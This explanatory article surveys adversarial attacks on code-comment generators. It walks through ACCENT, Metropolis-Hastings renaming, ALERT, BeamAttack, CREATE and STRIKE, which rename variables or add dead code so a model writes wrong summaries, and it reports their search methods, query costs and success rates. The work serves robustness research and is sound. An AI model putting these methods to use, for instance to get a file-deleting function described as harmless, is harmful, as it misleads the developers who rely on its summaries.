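# How edits that keep a program's behaviour can break the comments AI writes about it

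## Comment generators, behaviour-preserving edits and the scoring of comments

A code comment is a note in ordinary language inside a program, written for people and ignored by the computer. A comment generator is a model that reads source code and writes such a description of it. Researchers call the task code summarization or code comment generation, and they call the result a summary, whether it is one line or several paragraphs. Comment generators are in demand because good comments take time to write, as *Source Code Summarization in the Era of Large Language Models* (Sun, Miao and colleagues, 2024) points out, and comments are therefore often missing, out of date or at odds with the code.

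Renaming a variable, or adding a line that has no effect on the result, doesn't change what a program does, so a correct description of its behaviour stays correct. Yet researchers have found in experiments since 2021 that such edits can lead a comment generator to produce a summary that is wrong, empty or about something else, which matters to anyone who reads the summary instead of the code.

### How a model writes a comment

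The first neural comment generators were built only for this task. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Code Comment Generation* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual design, the encoder-decoder. Software first splits the code into tokens, such as names, keywords, brackets and operators. The encoder turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that reflects the token and its surroundings. The decoder then produces the comment one word at a time, using the words already produced as part of its input. Most later versions add attention, which lets the decoder draw on different parts of the code at each step instead of on a single vector for the whole function.

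A comment-generating network learns from a large collection of functions and the comments programmers wrote for them. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers until its output comes close to the human comments. This doesn't require the network to work out what a function computes. If functions called `getName` nearly always carry the comment "gets the name", the network can do well on them by using the name alone.

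A large language model does not need this special training; the user pastes in a function and asks for a comment. Sun and colleagues used the request "Please generate a short comment in one sentence for the following function", then tried four more elaborate methods, such as supplying worked examples or having the model criticise and revise its first answer. These often did not help. For GPT-3.5 on Java functions, GPT-4 rated the comments from the plain request 3.90 on a five-point scale and those from self-criticism 3.09. Both models date from 2023 and are several generations behind those in use now, but the one-sentence request is still common in these experiments.

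Summaries also differ in subject. Some describe what a function does, others why it exists, how to call it or how it works inside. The distinction between intent (what the code is for) and behaviour (what it computes when run) matters throughout the experiments.

Many programmers now read such summaries at work. In Sonar's *State of Code Developer Survey report* (2026), 78% of respondents reported that their team or company used AI to explain or understand existing code, and 66% of those users rated it very or extremely effective. The survey, conducted in October 2025, covered 1,149 people who had all used AI in their jobs in the previous year, so it excludes programmers who don't use AI at work. Sonar sells tools that check code, so it has a commercial interest in the subject.

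A second survey, run by the programmers' question-and-answer site Stack Overflow, suggests a lower figure. Ardan Labs' *What the 2026 Developer Survey Reveals About AI Adoption and Trust* (2026) reports that 49.7% of the developers surveyed used AI to understand or get started in a new codebase. Some of Ardan Labs' other percentages are two or three points higher than those in Stack Overflow's own *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), so the evidence supports nothing more precise than "about half".

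In Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), the most popular answer to the question about trusting AI output was "I trust it when I can easily verify the output", chosen by 48%. A summary of code is hard to verify, because people ask for one when they do not yet understand the code, and they would have to understand the code to check the summary.

### The same program in different words

A behaviour-preserving edit is a change to source code after which the program gives the same outputs for the same inputs. Here is a short function in the language Python that finds the smallest item in a list:

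```python
def smallest(items):
    best = items[0]
    for x in items:
        if x < best:
            best = x
    return best
```

And here is the same function after three edits:

```python
def pick(items):
    seen = items[0]
    count = 0
    for x in items:
        if x < seen:
            seen = x
    return seen
```

The function `smallest` has become `pick`, the variable `best` has become `seen`, and a new line sets `count` to zero. No later line uses `count`, so the new line is dead code: a statement that never affects the result. Given the list 7, 3, 5, both versions return 3. Given an empty list, both stop with the same error. (Other edits rearrange the structure of the code, for instance by turning one kind of loop into another.)

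Renaming preserves a program's behaviour only if the programmer changes every occurrence of the name and the new name doesn't clash with one already in use. If `best` becomes `seen` only in the first line of the function's body, Python stops with an error at the comparison, because `best` has no value yet. If `best` becomes `x` throughout, it clashes with the loop variable, which is also called `x`. The program still runs, but the comparison becomes `x < x`, which is never true, so the function returns the last item in the list, 5, instead of 3. Zhou and colleagues guard against such clashes by drawing replacement names from a pool that excludes names already in the program.

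Code elsewhere can depend on a name too. If another file calls `smallest(prices)`, renaming the function breaks that file unless the programmer also edits the call. In Python, even the name of an input can matter, since a caller may write `smallest(items=prices)`. This problem tends not to be visible in research datasets. CodeSearchNet, one of the most widely used, pairs individual functions with their comments, without showing the calls that renaming a function would break.

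Researchers can check an edited program by parsing, compiling or testing it, but each check can miss a change in behaviour. Parsing, in which software analyses the text by the grammar of the language, confirms that the edited text is still well-formed code. Compiling, in languages that require it, also catches a name that no longer refers to anything. Neither would catch the clash with `x`, because the result is valid code for a different function. Tests might catch it, depending on the input. A test on the list 7, 3, 5 exposes the fault, but a test on 7, 5, 3 does not, because the smallest item is already last. Dead code can also stop a program from compiling in one language but not another. The Go compiler rejects any function with an unused local variable, so a line that is harmless in Python can break a Go program.

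Asgari, de Koning and colleagues (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Deep Code Models*, reviewed 45 papers that use behaviour-preserving edits to test models of code. They want future work to measure how often the edited code compiles, and how natural and readable it looks.

Metamorphic testing compares a system's outputs with one another when nobody has a list of right answers. For example, a tester can test a sine program without knowing the sine of any particular number, by checking that $x$ and $\pi - x$ give the same result. For a model of code, the tester runs the model on the original program and on the edited one and looks for a difference in the outputs. This is easy when the model answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether a function contains a bug. It is much harder for a comment generator, because two summaries can differ in every important word and both be true.

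### Two meanings of "semantics"

Papers usually call these edits semantics-preserving. "Semantics" here covers both what the machine executes and what a reader learns from the names, and an edit can change the second without changing the first.

In an example from Zhou and colleagues, a function named `avg_velocity` divides `distance` by `time`. Renaming the function `density` and its inputs `mass` and `volume` leaves the division unchanged, but the two versions need different comments. Zhou and colleagues therefore do not count a changed comment here as a failure of the model. To rule out such cases, they accept a replacement name only if its vector is close to that of the original. The vectors come from word2vec, which gives similar vectors to words that appear in similar surroundings.

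This safeguard is weaker than it looks, because opposites also appear in similar contexts. Programmers use `min` and `max` in much the same places, as they do `open` and `close`, so a replacement can be similar by this measure and still reverse the meaning for a reader.

Whether the comment ought to change depends on what else the code contains. If someone renames `smallest` to `largest`, the function still returns the smallest item, as the comparison `x < best` shows. A model that now writes "returns the largest item" is plainly wrong about the behaviour. The velocity function contains only a division apart from its names, so a reader can't tell from the rest of the code that the programmer had moving objects in mind. Replacing those names with meaningless ones keeps the behaviour but removes the evidence of intent. A summary that then fails to mention velocity is not wrong, even though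 it will score badly against the original comment.

### Adversarial examples

A researcher can pick edits at random or hunt for the one that does the most damage. An adversarial example is an edited input that somebody has chosen, usually by search, because it makes a model's output worse. Zhou and colleagues write the search as an optimisation problem:

$$x^{*} = x + \delta, \qquad \delta = \underset{\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon}{\arg\max}\;\{L_{adv}(x+\delta) - \lambda\, C(\delta)\}$$

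Here $x$ is the original code and $\delta$ is the edit. $L_{adv}$ measures how much worse the model does on the edited code, $C$ represents the constraints of syntax and meaning, $\lambda$ is their weight, and $\epsilon$ limits the size of the edit. The best edit is therefore the one that most reduces the model's performance while staying small and meeting the constraints.

They offer the formula only as a framework, because it does not lead to an efficient method for programs. An attacker can use calculus to find which tiny change to a pixel's brightness in an image does the most harm. This doesn't work for names in code, because there is no name halfway between `index` and `count`. An attack on code, such as their own ACCENT, has to try whole names and see what happens.

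An attacker with white-box access knows the model's design and parameters and can calculate which tokens the output depends on most. An attacker with black-box access has little or no such knowledge and typically works by submitting code and reading the summaries that come back, as an ordinary user of a commercial model would. Adversarial examples found on one model often work on others, a property called transferability, so a black-box attacker can also search for examples on an available model and try them on the target.

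Attackers also have different goals. An untargeted attack succeeds if it makes the summary worse in any way. A targeted attack aims for a particular false output, such as a summary that describes a function as harmless when it deletes files. Targeted attacks are harder to carry out but more dangerous to a person relying on the summary, because a reader can tell that a nonsensical comment is wrong.

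An experiment that searches for the worst possible rename can show that a small change to an ordinary program is enough to cause a failure, but not how often the names programmers choose themselves would cause one.

### Scoring a summary

To find out whether an edit has made a summary worse, a researcher needs a score. The traditional yardstick is the reference comment, the one that a programmer wrote for the function, and the traditional score is BLEU, which researchers at IBM devised in 2002 for machine translation. BLEU measures how many short word sequences a summary shares with the reference:

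$$\text{BLEU} = BP \cdot \exp\left(\sum_{n=1}^{N} \frac{1}{N}\log p_n\right)$$

The term $p_n$ is the share of the summary's $n$-word sequences that also occur in the reference, counting a repeated sequence at most as many times as it occurs there. $N$ is usually 4, so the score combines matches for sequences of one to four words. The brevity penalty, $BP$, stops very short summaries from scoring well. It equals $e^{1-r/c}$ if the summary has $c$ words and the reference has a larger number, $r$, and 1 otherwise.

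Take the reference "returns the smallest item" and two candidate summaries, one false and one true.

| Summary | Single words | Pairs | Triples | Fours | BLEU, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "returns the largest item" (false) | 3 of 4 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 1 | 0.50 |
| "gives back the minimum element" (true) | 1 of 5 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 2 | 0.24 |

The formula in effect multiplies the shares together, so a single zero would make the whole score zero. Programs that score single sentences therefore apply a correction called smoothing. A common version adds one to the top and bottom of every fraction except the first. The false summary then gets $(3/4 \times 2/4 \times 1/3 \times 1/2)^{1/4} = 0.50$ and the true one $(1/5 \times 1/5 \times 1/4 \times 1/3)^{1/4} \approx 0.24$. The false summary scores about twice as high as the true one, whose only match with the reference is the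 word "the". Other corrections give different scores, so researchers have good reason to follow Asgari and colleagues' advice to cite the exact formula behind each score. Papers often multiply the result by 100.

SBERT similarity is an attempt to get past wording. A language model called Sentence-BERT turns each sentence into a vector, and the score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

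$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

The cosine similarity between two sentence vectors runs from −1 to 1, and a higher score means the sentences are closer in meaning. A paraphrase such as "gives back the minimum element" can get credit here that it wouldn't get under BLEU. But a sentence's vector reflects its topic and general shape as well as its exact claim. "Returns the smallest item" and "returns the largest item" have the same topic and differ in one word, so if the first is the reference, the second can still score high even though it is false.

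Sun and colleagues tested these scores against human judgement. Fifteen volunteers, all of them students with more than three years' experience of software development, rated summaries of 150 functions from 1 to 5. They saw the reference comment and the summaries of four language models in mixed order, without knowing which was which. GPT-4 rated the same summaries. These are the averages for the 50 Java functions, with both similarity scores multiplied by 100:

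| Source of the summary | BLEU | SBERT similarity | GPT-4's rating | Human rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarChat-β | 18.95 | 61.97 | 2.50 | 3.18 |
| CodeLlama-Instruct | 13.00 | 59.61 | 3.64 | 3.93 |
| GPT-3.5 | 12.49 | 59.47 | 3.82 | 4.00 |
| GPT-4 | 9.46 | 58.83 | 4.50 | 4.17 |
| Reference comments | – | – | 2.80 | 3.19 |

BLEU and SBERT similarity both rank the four models in exactly the reverse of the human order, though the SBERT scores lie within about three points of one another. The sample is only fifty functions, and the pattern is less clear for Python and C. Part of the explanation may be that the volunteers thought the reference comments mediocre, with averages between 3.05 and 3.56 across the three languages (bottom row). A summary that improves on a mediocre comment has to differ from it. When BLEU falls after an edit, the summary may therefore have become false, or the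 model may have described the same behaviour in different words.

Human rating does not depend on a reference. *Can Large Language Models Serve as Evaluators for Code Summarization?* (2024) describes it as the gold standard, but laborious and hard to scale. A single quality score also mixes accuracy with fluency and brevity, and averaging can hide an error that only a few raters noticed. If twelve of fifteen volunteers give a fluent but false summary a 5 and the three who notice the error give it a 1, the average is 4.2, slightly above GPT-4's score in the table.

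Rating summaries with a language model costs little, and in the Java table it ranks the four models in the same order as the volunteers did. Agreement on individual summaries is weaker. Sun and colleagues report rank correlations with the volunteers of between 0.28 and 0.65 for most of the models, where 1 would be perfect agreement. GPT-4 may also have been biased towards its own summaries, since on Java and C they were the only ones it rated higher on average than the volunteers did. The instructions asked it to give a single mark for accuracy, natural and concise expression, and usefulness to the developer, so a false summary could still gain credit for its style.

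The more serious problem arises when the code has been edited to mislead. The rating model receives the same names as the comment generator, so a false name that led the generator to write a wrong comment may well lead the rater to accept it. An experimenter can reduce this risk by showing the rater the original program, which behaves identically to the edited one.

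## The ACCENT attack, which changes two or three names

ACCENT, a program built by Zhou and colleagues in 2021, searches for new names that make a comment generator describe a function badly. It takes the function, the comment its programmer wrote and access to the generator. It tries new names one at a time, finds the ones that spoil the generated comment most, and puts two or three of them into the function together.

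### How ACCENT picks the names

ACCENT first parses the code into a syntax tree, which records the grammatical role of each word. It uses the tree to distinguish names from keywords and from words inside quoted text. In the function `smallest`, shown earlier, this step finds four names: `smallest`, `items`, `best` and `x`.

For each name, ACCENT then draws up a list of five candidates. It takes the five names whose word2vec vectors have the highest cosine similarity to that of the original, leaving out any that the program already contains. (A later passage in the paper, on the limits of the study, describes the candidates as picked at random. That contradicts the description of the method, and it would defeat the purpose of the list, which is to keep the new name close in meaning to the old one.)

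Now the trials start. Let $x$ be the original program, $y$ the reference comment and $F$ the comment generator, so that $F(x)$ is the summary it writes for $x$. Let $x_{v \to w}$ be the same program with the name $v$ replaced by $w$ throughout. The damage from one replacement is the fall in BLEU:

$$\Delta(v,w) = \text{BLEU}(F(x),\,y) - \text{BLEU}(F(x_{v \to w}),\,y)$$

For each name $v$, ACCENT keeps the candidate with the largest fall and discards the other four:

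$$w^{*} = \underset{w}{\arg\max}\;\Delta(v,w)$$

That leaves one replacement per name, and ACCENT still has to decide which of them to use. It ranks the names by

$$R(v) = \Delta(v,w^{*}) \cdot \cos(e_v, e_x)$$

where $e_v$ is the vector of the name and $e_x$ a vector for the program as a whole. A name ranks high if replacing it does a lot of damage and if its meaning lies close to that of the whole program. ACCENT replaces the top two or three names and stops.

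With made-up numbers, the ranking for `smallest` might look like this:

| Name | Best replacement | Fall in BLEU | Similarity to program | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `smallest` | `minimum` | 0.40 | 0.6 | 0.240 |
| `items` | `elements` | 0.10 | 0.8 | 0.080 |
| `best` | `top` | 0.15 | 0.4 | 0.060 |
| `x` | `y` | 0.02 | 0.3 | 0.006 |

If ACCENT is allowed to change two names, it changes `smallest` and `items`. Replacing `best` would do more damage than replacing `items`, but `best` is less related to the program's overall subject, so ACCENT ranks it third.

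The search needs few summaries from the comment generator. For a small function with four names and five candidate replacements for each, the attacker needs 21 summaries, one for the original code and 20 for the replacements. Trying every possible pair of replacements would take 150. However, ACCENT measures each replacement alone, with all the other names still in place, so it would miss any two changes that do little harm separately but a great deal together. Its results therefore show damage that an attacker can do with a quick search, and a slower search might find worse.

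### The attacker needs the reference comment

ACCENT counts as a black-box attack, but it needs a human-written comment for each program it takes as input. Every trial ends with a BLEU score, which requires that comment as a reference.

A company testing its own comment generator has plenty of such pairs, but an attacker trying to get misleading code past another company's tool may not, especially if the code has no comment yet. The attacker could write a reference comment or use the model's own summary of the unedited code instead. Using the model's summary would find names that change the output, but it wouldn't show that the new output is worse.

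Papers on these attacks have not always made clear who has the reference summaries. *Towards Effective Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Code Models* (Duan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) states that, in its experiments, whoever runs the benchmark has them. It describes its aim as controlled testing of robustness, not as showing that an outsider without the summaries could fool a live service. ACCENT's results should be read the same way.

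### Two new names and a different comment

One of the paper's examples is a Java method that returns a response as an array of bytes. ACCENT renames `bytes` to `toBytes` and `output` to `rawOutput`. This changes the generated comment from "get response as byte array" to "get explicitly number of bytes from byte array".

The second comment is in bad English. It is also wrong and could mislead readers, because it mentions a number of bytes when the method returns the bytes themselves. Neither new name suggests a count. `rawOutput` still refers to output, and `toBytes` still refers to bytes, though it is an odd name for a variable because it sounds like a conversion.

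Taking the first comment as the reference, the overlap is as follows:

| Length of sequence | In the new comment | Also in the old one | Which |
|---|---|---|---|
| One word | 8 | 3 | "get", "byte", "array" |
| Two words | 7 | 1 | "byte array" |
| Three words | 6 | 0 | – |
| Four words | 5 | 0 | – |

"Bytes" does not match "byte", because BLEU counts only exact word matches. With the add-one smoothing described earlier, the score is $(3/8 \times 2/8 \times 1/7 \times 1/6)^{1/4} \approx 0.22$. The old comment scores 1 against itself, so by this measure the two replacements lower the score by 78%. Without smoothing, the new comment would score zero.

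In this case the drop in BLEU reflects a real error.

### What happened to five comment generators

Zhou and colleagues used ACCENT to attack five comment generators on a Java dataset and a Python dataset, both containing functions paired with their comments. Three of the five show the range of outcomes. The Transformer is a small network with the same basic design as today's large language models. CSCG learns both to write comments for code and to write code from comments, so that each task can improve the other. Rencos searches its training collection for functions similar to the new one, then uses them along with the new function to write the comment.

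These are the BLEU scores on Java when ACCENT changes two names, with the relative degradation, the share of the original score that is lost:

| Comment generator | Original code | Two names changed | Relative degradation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 44.58 | 13.23 | 70% |
| CSCG | 42.39 | 8.85 | 79% |
| Rencos | 44.0 | 40.68 | 8% |

Rencos, the Transformer and CSCG score almost the same on the original code. After two name changes, Rencos scores more than three times as high as the Transformer and more than four times as high as CSCG. A user could not have predicted this gap from the scores on the original code.

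CSCG also did badly on Python, where it lost 61.39% of its score according to the table of results. (The running text has 37.77%, which doesn't agree with the table.)

Rencos probably resists the attack because it retrieves similar code. Changing two names leaves the rest of the function as it was, so the search can still find the same similar functions in the collection, with their original names and comments. Java programs are full of short methods that thousands of programmers have written in nearly the same form, and Rencos can use these as matches. It would have less to use for code unlike anything in its collection, and there is no reason to think it would resist the attack as well there.

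These losses come from a deliberate search, so renaming two variables while tidying up is unlikely to cause a 70% loss. All five models are also outdated. Programmers now get their summaries from far more capable general large language models, and the 2021 BLEU scores don't show how often those models go wrong.

Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*, found that the newer large language models they tested also relied too much on names. *Bridging Code Graphs and Large Language Models for Better Code Understanding* (2025) reports that a fine-tuned seven-billion-parameter language model scored 15.2% lower when its input had random names.

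### Renaming at random, and renaming by Metropolis-Hastings

To test whether ACCENT's careful choice of names is necessary, Zhou and colleagues used two other kinds of renaming as baselines. The simpler one replaces names at random. The other is the Metropolis-Hastings Modifier (MHM), which Zhang, Li and colleagues introduced a year before ACCENT in *Generating Adversarial Examples for Holding Robustness of Source Code Processing Models* (2020).

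MHM also draws its names at random, but it decides after each draw whether to keep the change. Zhang and colleagues designed it for classifiers, models that choose one label from a fixed list. In each round MHM picks one of the names in the program, with equal probability for all of them, and then picks a replacement in the same way from a set of names that the program does not contain. It makes no attempt to find a similar name. It renames, runs the classifier, and accepts the change with probability

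$$\alpha = \min\left\{1,\; \frac{\pi(x')\,Q(x \mid x')}{\pi(x)\,Q(x' \mid x)}\right\} \approx \min\left\{1,\; \frac{1 - C_y(x')}{1 - C_y(x)}\right\}$$

Here $x$ is the program before the change, $x'$ is the program after it, and $C_y$ is the probability that the classifier assigns to the correct label. The function $\pi$ measures how desirable a program is to the attacker. Zhang and colleagues make it proportional to $1 - C_y$, so a program is more desirable when the classifier assigns a lower probability to the correct label. $Q$ is the probability of proposing a particular change. MHM draws all names with equal probability, so proposing a change is about as likely as proposing its reversal, and the two $Q$ terms cancel.

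Suppose the classifier's confidence in the right label falls from 0.9 to 0.7. The ratio is $0.3/0.1 = 3$, which is above 1, so MHM always accepts the change. If the next proposal raises the confidence to 0.85, the ratio is $0.15/0.3 = 0.5$, and MHM accepts it half the time. MHM is designed to accept some backward steps because a search that accepted only improvements could get stuck on a set of names that no single change would make more harmful, even though a more harmful set is two or three changes away.

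Zhang and colleagues tested MHM on two classifiers that identify which of 104 programming exercises a program solves. The programs were written in C and C++ and had been submitted to a website of such exercises. Out of 1,000 programs that each classifier had labelled correctly, MHM made one classifier mislabel 71.3% and the other, then the best available, mislabel 92.1%. Every altered program compiled and gave the same results as the original on the test cases. An attack borrowed from research on ordinary prose made the first classifier mislabel more programs, 92.5%, but only 11.1% of those altered programs were still valid code.

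A comment generator has no list of labels, so anyone who turns MHM on one needs another measure of damage. Du, Wen and colleagues (2023), in *An Extensive Study on Adversarial Attack against Pre-trained Models of Code*, count an attack as successful when the BLEU score against the reference comment falls to zero. They attacked three models that had learned from large bodies of code before anyone trained them to write comments, and used 4,000 Java functions. The table gives the success rates, with the average number of times each attack queried a model per function:

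| Attack | CodeBERT | CodeGPT | PLBART | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MHM | 93.8% | 87.1% | 90.8% | 580 |
| WIR-Random | 79.8% | 52.9% | 62.0% | 109 |
| ACCENT | 64.9% | 21.2% | 53.7% | 53 |

WIR-Random replaces each name in turn with the meaningless "UNK" to find out which names matter most, then tries random replacements for them, starting with the one that matters most.

MHM has a much higher success rate than ACCENT but needs about eleven times as many queries. Du and colleagues gave ACCENT 30 candidates per name, instead of the five it originally used, and removed the limit on how many names it could replace, which should have helped it. They let MHM run for up to 100 rounds.

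The difference in success rates overstates MHM's advantage, though. Du and colleagues found that MHM and WIR-Random, which pick names at random, produced the least natural code. They suggest that the model may fail on such programs because they are unlike its training data. Random names also remove clues to what the code is meant to do, so some of MHM's successes may be summaries as good as the altered code allows. ACCENT is designed to avoid these problems by choosing names close to the old ones. This makes it fail more often, but its successes are better evidence of a fault in the model.

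The three models' BLEU scores also had less room to fall. Their averages were between 15 and 19 before any attack, compared with more than 40 for the older models in ACCENT's Java experiment, which used a different dataset.

### Do the altered programs mislead other models?

ACCENT chooses names by their effect on one particular comment generator. Zhou and colleagues also tested the altered programs on other generators, which were not used in the search. The programs lowered those generators' scores too, and they generally transferred better than programs altered by the baseline methods. ACCENT usually beat Metropolis-Hastings renaming in these tests. Zhou and colleagues write that it did so in every case, but their tables contain exceptions.

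Transfer helps an attacker who cannot query the real target, and it also suggests where the fault comes from. If each network had its own arbitrary weak spots, names chosen to confuse one would have little effect on another. The names do carry over, which points to something the models share, most obviously their training data.

### Why a changed name changes the comment

Zhou and colleagues attribute this to programmers reusing words from names in their comments. A method with `response` in its name tends to have "response" in its comment. As in the earlier case of `getName`, the network learns to map the word in the name to the word in the comment. When the name changes, the network generates a summary based on the comments that went with the new word in the training data, and the unchanged code around the name has too little influence to correct it.

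Shen and colleagues point out that names are informative in code as people ordinarily write it, and that it is expected and often beneficial for a model to use them. Problems arise when a name is no longer a good guide to the code and the model still relies on it as much as before.

MHM found an example of such a link among the programming exercises. One program contained the name `sushu`, which is Chinese for "prime number" in Latin letters. Zhang and colleagues' classifier recognised the program correctly, but when MHM changed `sushu` to `maxindex`, the classifier assigned it to a different exercise, although the code still behaved the same. This didn't require a general understanding of Chinese, because enough programs about prime numbers in the collection used `sushu` for it to work as a label.

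If the explanation is right, the names that share most words with the comment should be the most dangerous ones to change, and for a Java method those are presumably the name of the method itself and the names of its parameters. Du and colleagues' results fit this closely. They limited MHM to names in one kind of place at a time and let it change at most three of them in CodeBERT's input. These are the success rates:

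| Where the names stand | Writing comments | Detecting vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Method name and parameters | 88.8% | 19.8% |
| `for` statements | 35.1% | 18.4% |
| `if` statements | 32.4% | 21.1% |
| `try` statements | 30.8% | 15.2% |
| `return` statements | 29.8% | 10.6% |
| `throw` statements | 27.1% | 7.4% |

For comments, the method name and parameters stand out from the rest. Changing just one of them was enough in 61.3% of cases. The right-hand column shows the same attack on a version of the model used to detect security flaws in code, where the method name and parameters don't stand out. The two columns use different definitions of success, so only the pattern within each is worth comparing. Comments, unlike verdicts on security flaws, usually contain words from the method name.

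BLEU, the measure of success, probably exaggerates the contrast. If the reference comment repeats the words of the method name, a summary without those words is unlikely to match much of it, even if the summary is accurate. The model learns to rely on names because they overlap with comments, and the same overlap determines how far its BLEU score falls when the names change.

*Studying Vulnerable Code Entities in R*, a small 2024 study of comment generators for the statistical language R, provides some support from another language. It used a different attack and found that names were the most vulnerable part of the code, ahead of some symbols specific to R. Zhou and colleagues' own remedy, which masks names during training, is also based on the idea that names are the weak point.

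### Does a new name deserve a new comment?

Zhou and colleagues anticipate the objection that perhaps a comment should change when the names do, since names help readers understand a program. They concede this for their own example, described earlier, in which `avg_velocity`, with inputs `distance` and `time`, becomes `density`, with inputs `mass` and `volume`.

The list of five nearest names may not exclude even this case. Velocity and density are both physical quantities that programs calculate by division, so their vectors could be neighbours in a collection with enough scientific code.

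The density version is convincing because its three new names agree with one another. ACCENT chooses each replacement separately, by the damage it does, without considering whether the names make sense together. If it changed `avg_velocity` to `density` and `distance` to `mass`, but left `time` alone, the function would divide a mass by a time and call the result a density, so no comment about density would be correct. ACCENT therefore probably produces few sets of names as consistent as the density version, though nobody seems to have counted them.

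The objection does not apply to `bytes` and `toBytes`. The subject and the behaviour are the same, but the new comment describes a number that the method does not return.

The objection does more harm to the scores. Suppose the reference comment for the velocity function is "returns the average velocity of the object", and after a fully consistent change of names the model writes "returns the average density of the object". The new comment is just right for the new names. It differs in one word out of seven, and yet its smoothed BLEU score is

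$$\left(\tfrac{6}{7} \times \tfrac{5}{7} \times \tfrac{3}{6} \times \tfrac{1}{5}\right)^{1/4} \approx 0.50$$

The score falls by half even though the model has made no mistake. Without smoothing it would be zero, because "density" sits in the middle and breaks every sequence of four words. Smoothing also affects which attacks Du and colleagues count as successful, since their threshold is a score of zero. They take zero to mean that the summary doesn't match the reference at all, which is true for common kinds of smoothing. Duan and colleagues use the same threshold but describe it more cautiously as the loss of overlap in sequences of four words. By that description, the density comment would count as a successful attack.

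So the 70% that the Transformer lost cannot be the share of its comments that became false. Some of the loss must come from comments that correctly changed one word to match the new names, and BLEU does not measure how much. For the same reason, Rencos deserves less credit than its 8% suggests. A model that copies from functions similar to the original keeps the old comment when it should, but would also tend to keep it when the new names required a different one.

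One partial remedy is to change the reference comment along with the code. Shen and colleagues do this for the function's name, replacing it in the reference if it occurs there word for word. They leave the rest of the text unchanged, including parameter names. If the reference mentions an object's velocity without quoting `avg_velocity`, a model that correctly describes density after the renaming would still lose points.

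### Later attacks by renaming

Since 2021, researchers have kept ACCENT's basic plan but improved each part of it: listing candidate names, deciding which names in the program to attack first, and searching.

*Natural Attack for Pre-trained Models of Code* (2022) later introduced ALERT, which blanks out a name and has a model trained on code predict replacements from the surrounding lines. Word2vec, by contrast, lists the same neighbours for `count` in every program. ALERT first runs a quick search and, if that fails, a slower genetic algorithm, which combines and varies the best attempts so far. Against the three comment generators in Du and colleagues' study, ALERT succeeded on 49%, 24% and 54% of functions. This was about as often as ACCENT on two of them and less often on CodeBERT. ALERT used about 660 queries on average, compared with 53 for ACCENT.

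Du and colleagues used their finding about places to build their own attack, BeamAttack. It starts with the names most likely to matter for the task and explores several promising combinations at once, instead of fixing each name permanently before moving to the next. On CodeBERT's comments, it had a success rate of 51.5%, compared with 48.6% for ALERT, and used a third fewer queries.

*Adversarial Attack and Robustness Improvement on Code Summarization*, by Ding, Huang and colleagues (2024), presents CREATE, which, like ACCENT, specifically targets comment generators. Ding and colleagues designed it so that the altered programs still compile and stay close in meaning to the originals. On a large Java dataset, CREATE lowered comment quality by at least 40%, more than the attacks they compared it with, and the altered programs had a similarity of about 0.8 to the originals. ACCENT's reductions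 of 70% and 79% were measured on different models, so we can't use these figures to rank the two methods.

Wen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Variable Renaming-Based Adversarial Test Generation for Code Model*, split existing attacks into their parts and recombined them, testing three ways of listing candidate names and seven ways of searching. The best lists came from choosing names that kept the vector of the entire renamed function close to that of the original. Genetic search was the most effective single method in 7 of the 12 settings. The study covered only tasks with a fixed set of answers, so it is unknown whether the same combination would work best on comments.

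The most recent of these attacks, Duan and colleagues' STRIKE, does not rely on renaming alone. A large language model first adds harmless-looking lines or rearranges the code, and STRIKE changes names only if that is not enough. These edits are harder to verify than renaming. A program can check that a consistent renaming has changed nothing but the name, but checking rewritten statements requires running the code, and the functions in the usual comment datasets are fragments that often cannot run by themselves. Duan and colleagues check that the altered fragments are grammatical and have people judge them, but they do not claim to have shown that the behaviour is the same.

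## Changing the structure of code while keeping its behaviour

ACCENT and most of its successors change the names in a program but not its statements. An attacker can also rewrite the statements, for instance by swapping the two sides of a multiplication, or add dead code. Some of these edits do a lot of harm to the generated comments, which suggests that comment generators don't rely only on names, but much of the harm comes from new words the edits add.

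### Predicting a method's name

*Semantic Robustness of Models of Source Code* (Ramakrishnan, Henkel and colleagues, 2020) reports the main early test of such edits. The models it tested predicted a method's name from its body, with the real name hidden, rather than writing full comments. Researchers treat this task as a small version of code summarization because a good name summarizes the method in one phrase.

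The score is F1, which compares the words in the predicted name with the words in the real one:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

$P$ is the share of the predicted words that occur in the real name, and $R$ is the share of the real name's words that the model predicted. If the real name is `indexOfTarget` and the model predicts `indexOf`, then $P = 1$, $R = 2/3$ and F1 is 0.8. Papers usually multiply F1 by 100.

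Ramakrishnan and colleagues tested two models. The first, seq2seq, reads code as a sequence of words, with names such as `indexOf` split into their parts. The second, code2seq, reads paths from one leaf of the syntax tree to another, so it receives more information about structure. Both are small networks that predate large language models, and their scores are now of historical interest.

In one example, code2seq correctly named a Java method `indexOfTarget`. After someone added print statements for logging, the model predicted `search`. This prediction gets an F1 score of zero because the two names share no words, but `search` is a fair, if vague, name for code that looks for a target. Like BLEU, F1 can penalise a change of wording even when the meaning is similar, so some of the losses below must come from wording alone.

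### Eight edits with blanks in them

The attacker in this study has eight edits to choose from. Seven of them leave a blank, which Ramakrishnan and colleagues call a hole, for the attacker to fill with a word. These are examples in Java, with the hole shown as a line:

| Edit | Example |
|---|---|
| Add dead code | `if (false) { int ____ = 0; }` |
| Add a print statement | `System.out.println("____");` |
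| Wrap the method in try-catch | `try { ... } catch (Exception ____) { throw ____; }` |
| Rename a local variable | `int ____ = items[0];` |
| Rename a parameter | `int f(int[] ____)` |
| Rename a field | `return this.____;` |
| Replace `true` or `false` | `done = ("____" == "____");` |
| Unroll a `while` loop once | `if (n > 0) { n--; while (n > 0) { n--; } }` |

A field is a variable that belongs to an object rather than to a single method. The try-catch edit catches any error and passes it on unchanged. Unrolling writes out the first round of a loop separately and is the only edit without a hole.

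Not all of these edits strictly preserve behaviour. An added print statement puts new text on the screen, although a summary that ignores it would usually still be correct. The attacker may also add dead code at the end of a method, but if the method ends with a `return`, the Java compiler rejects any statement after it.

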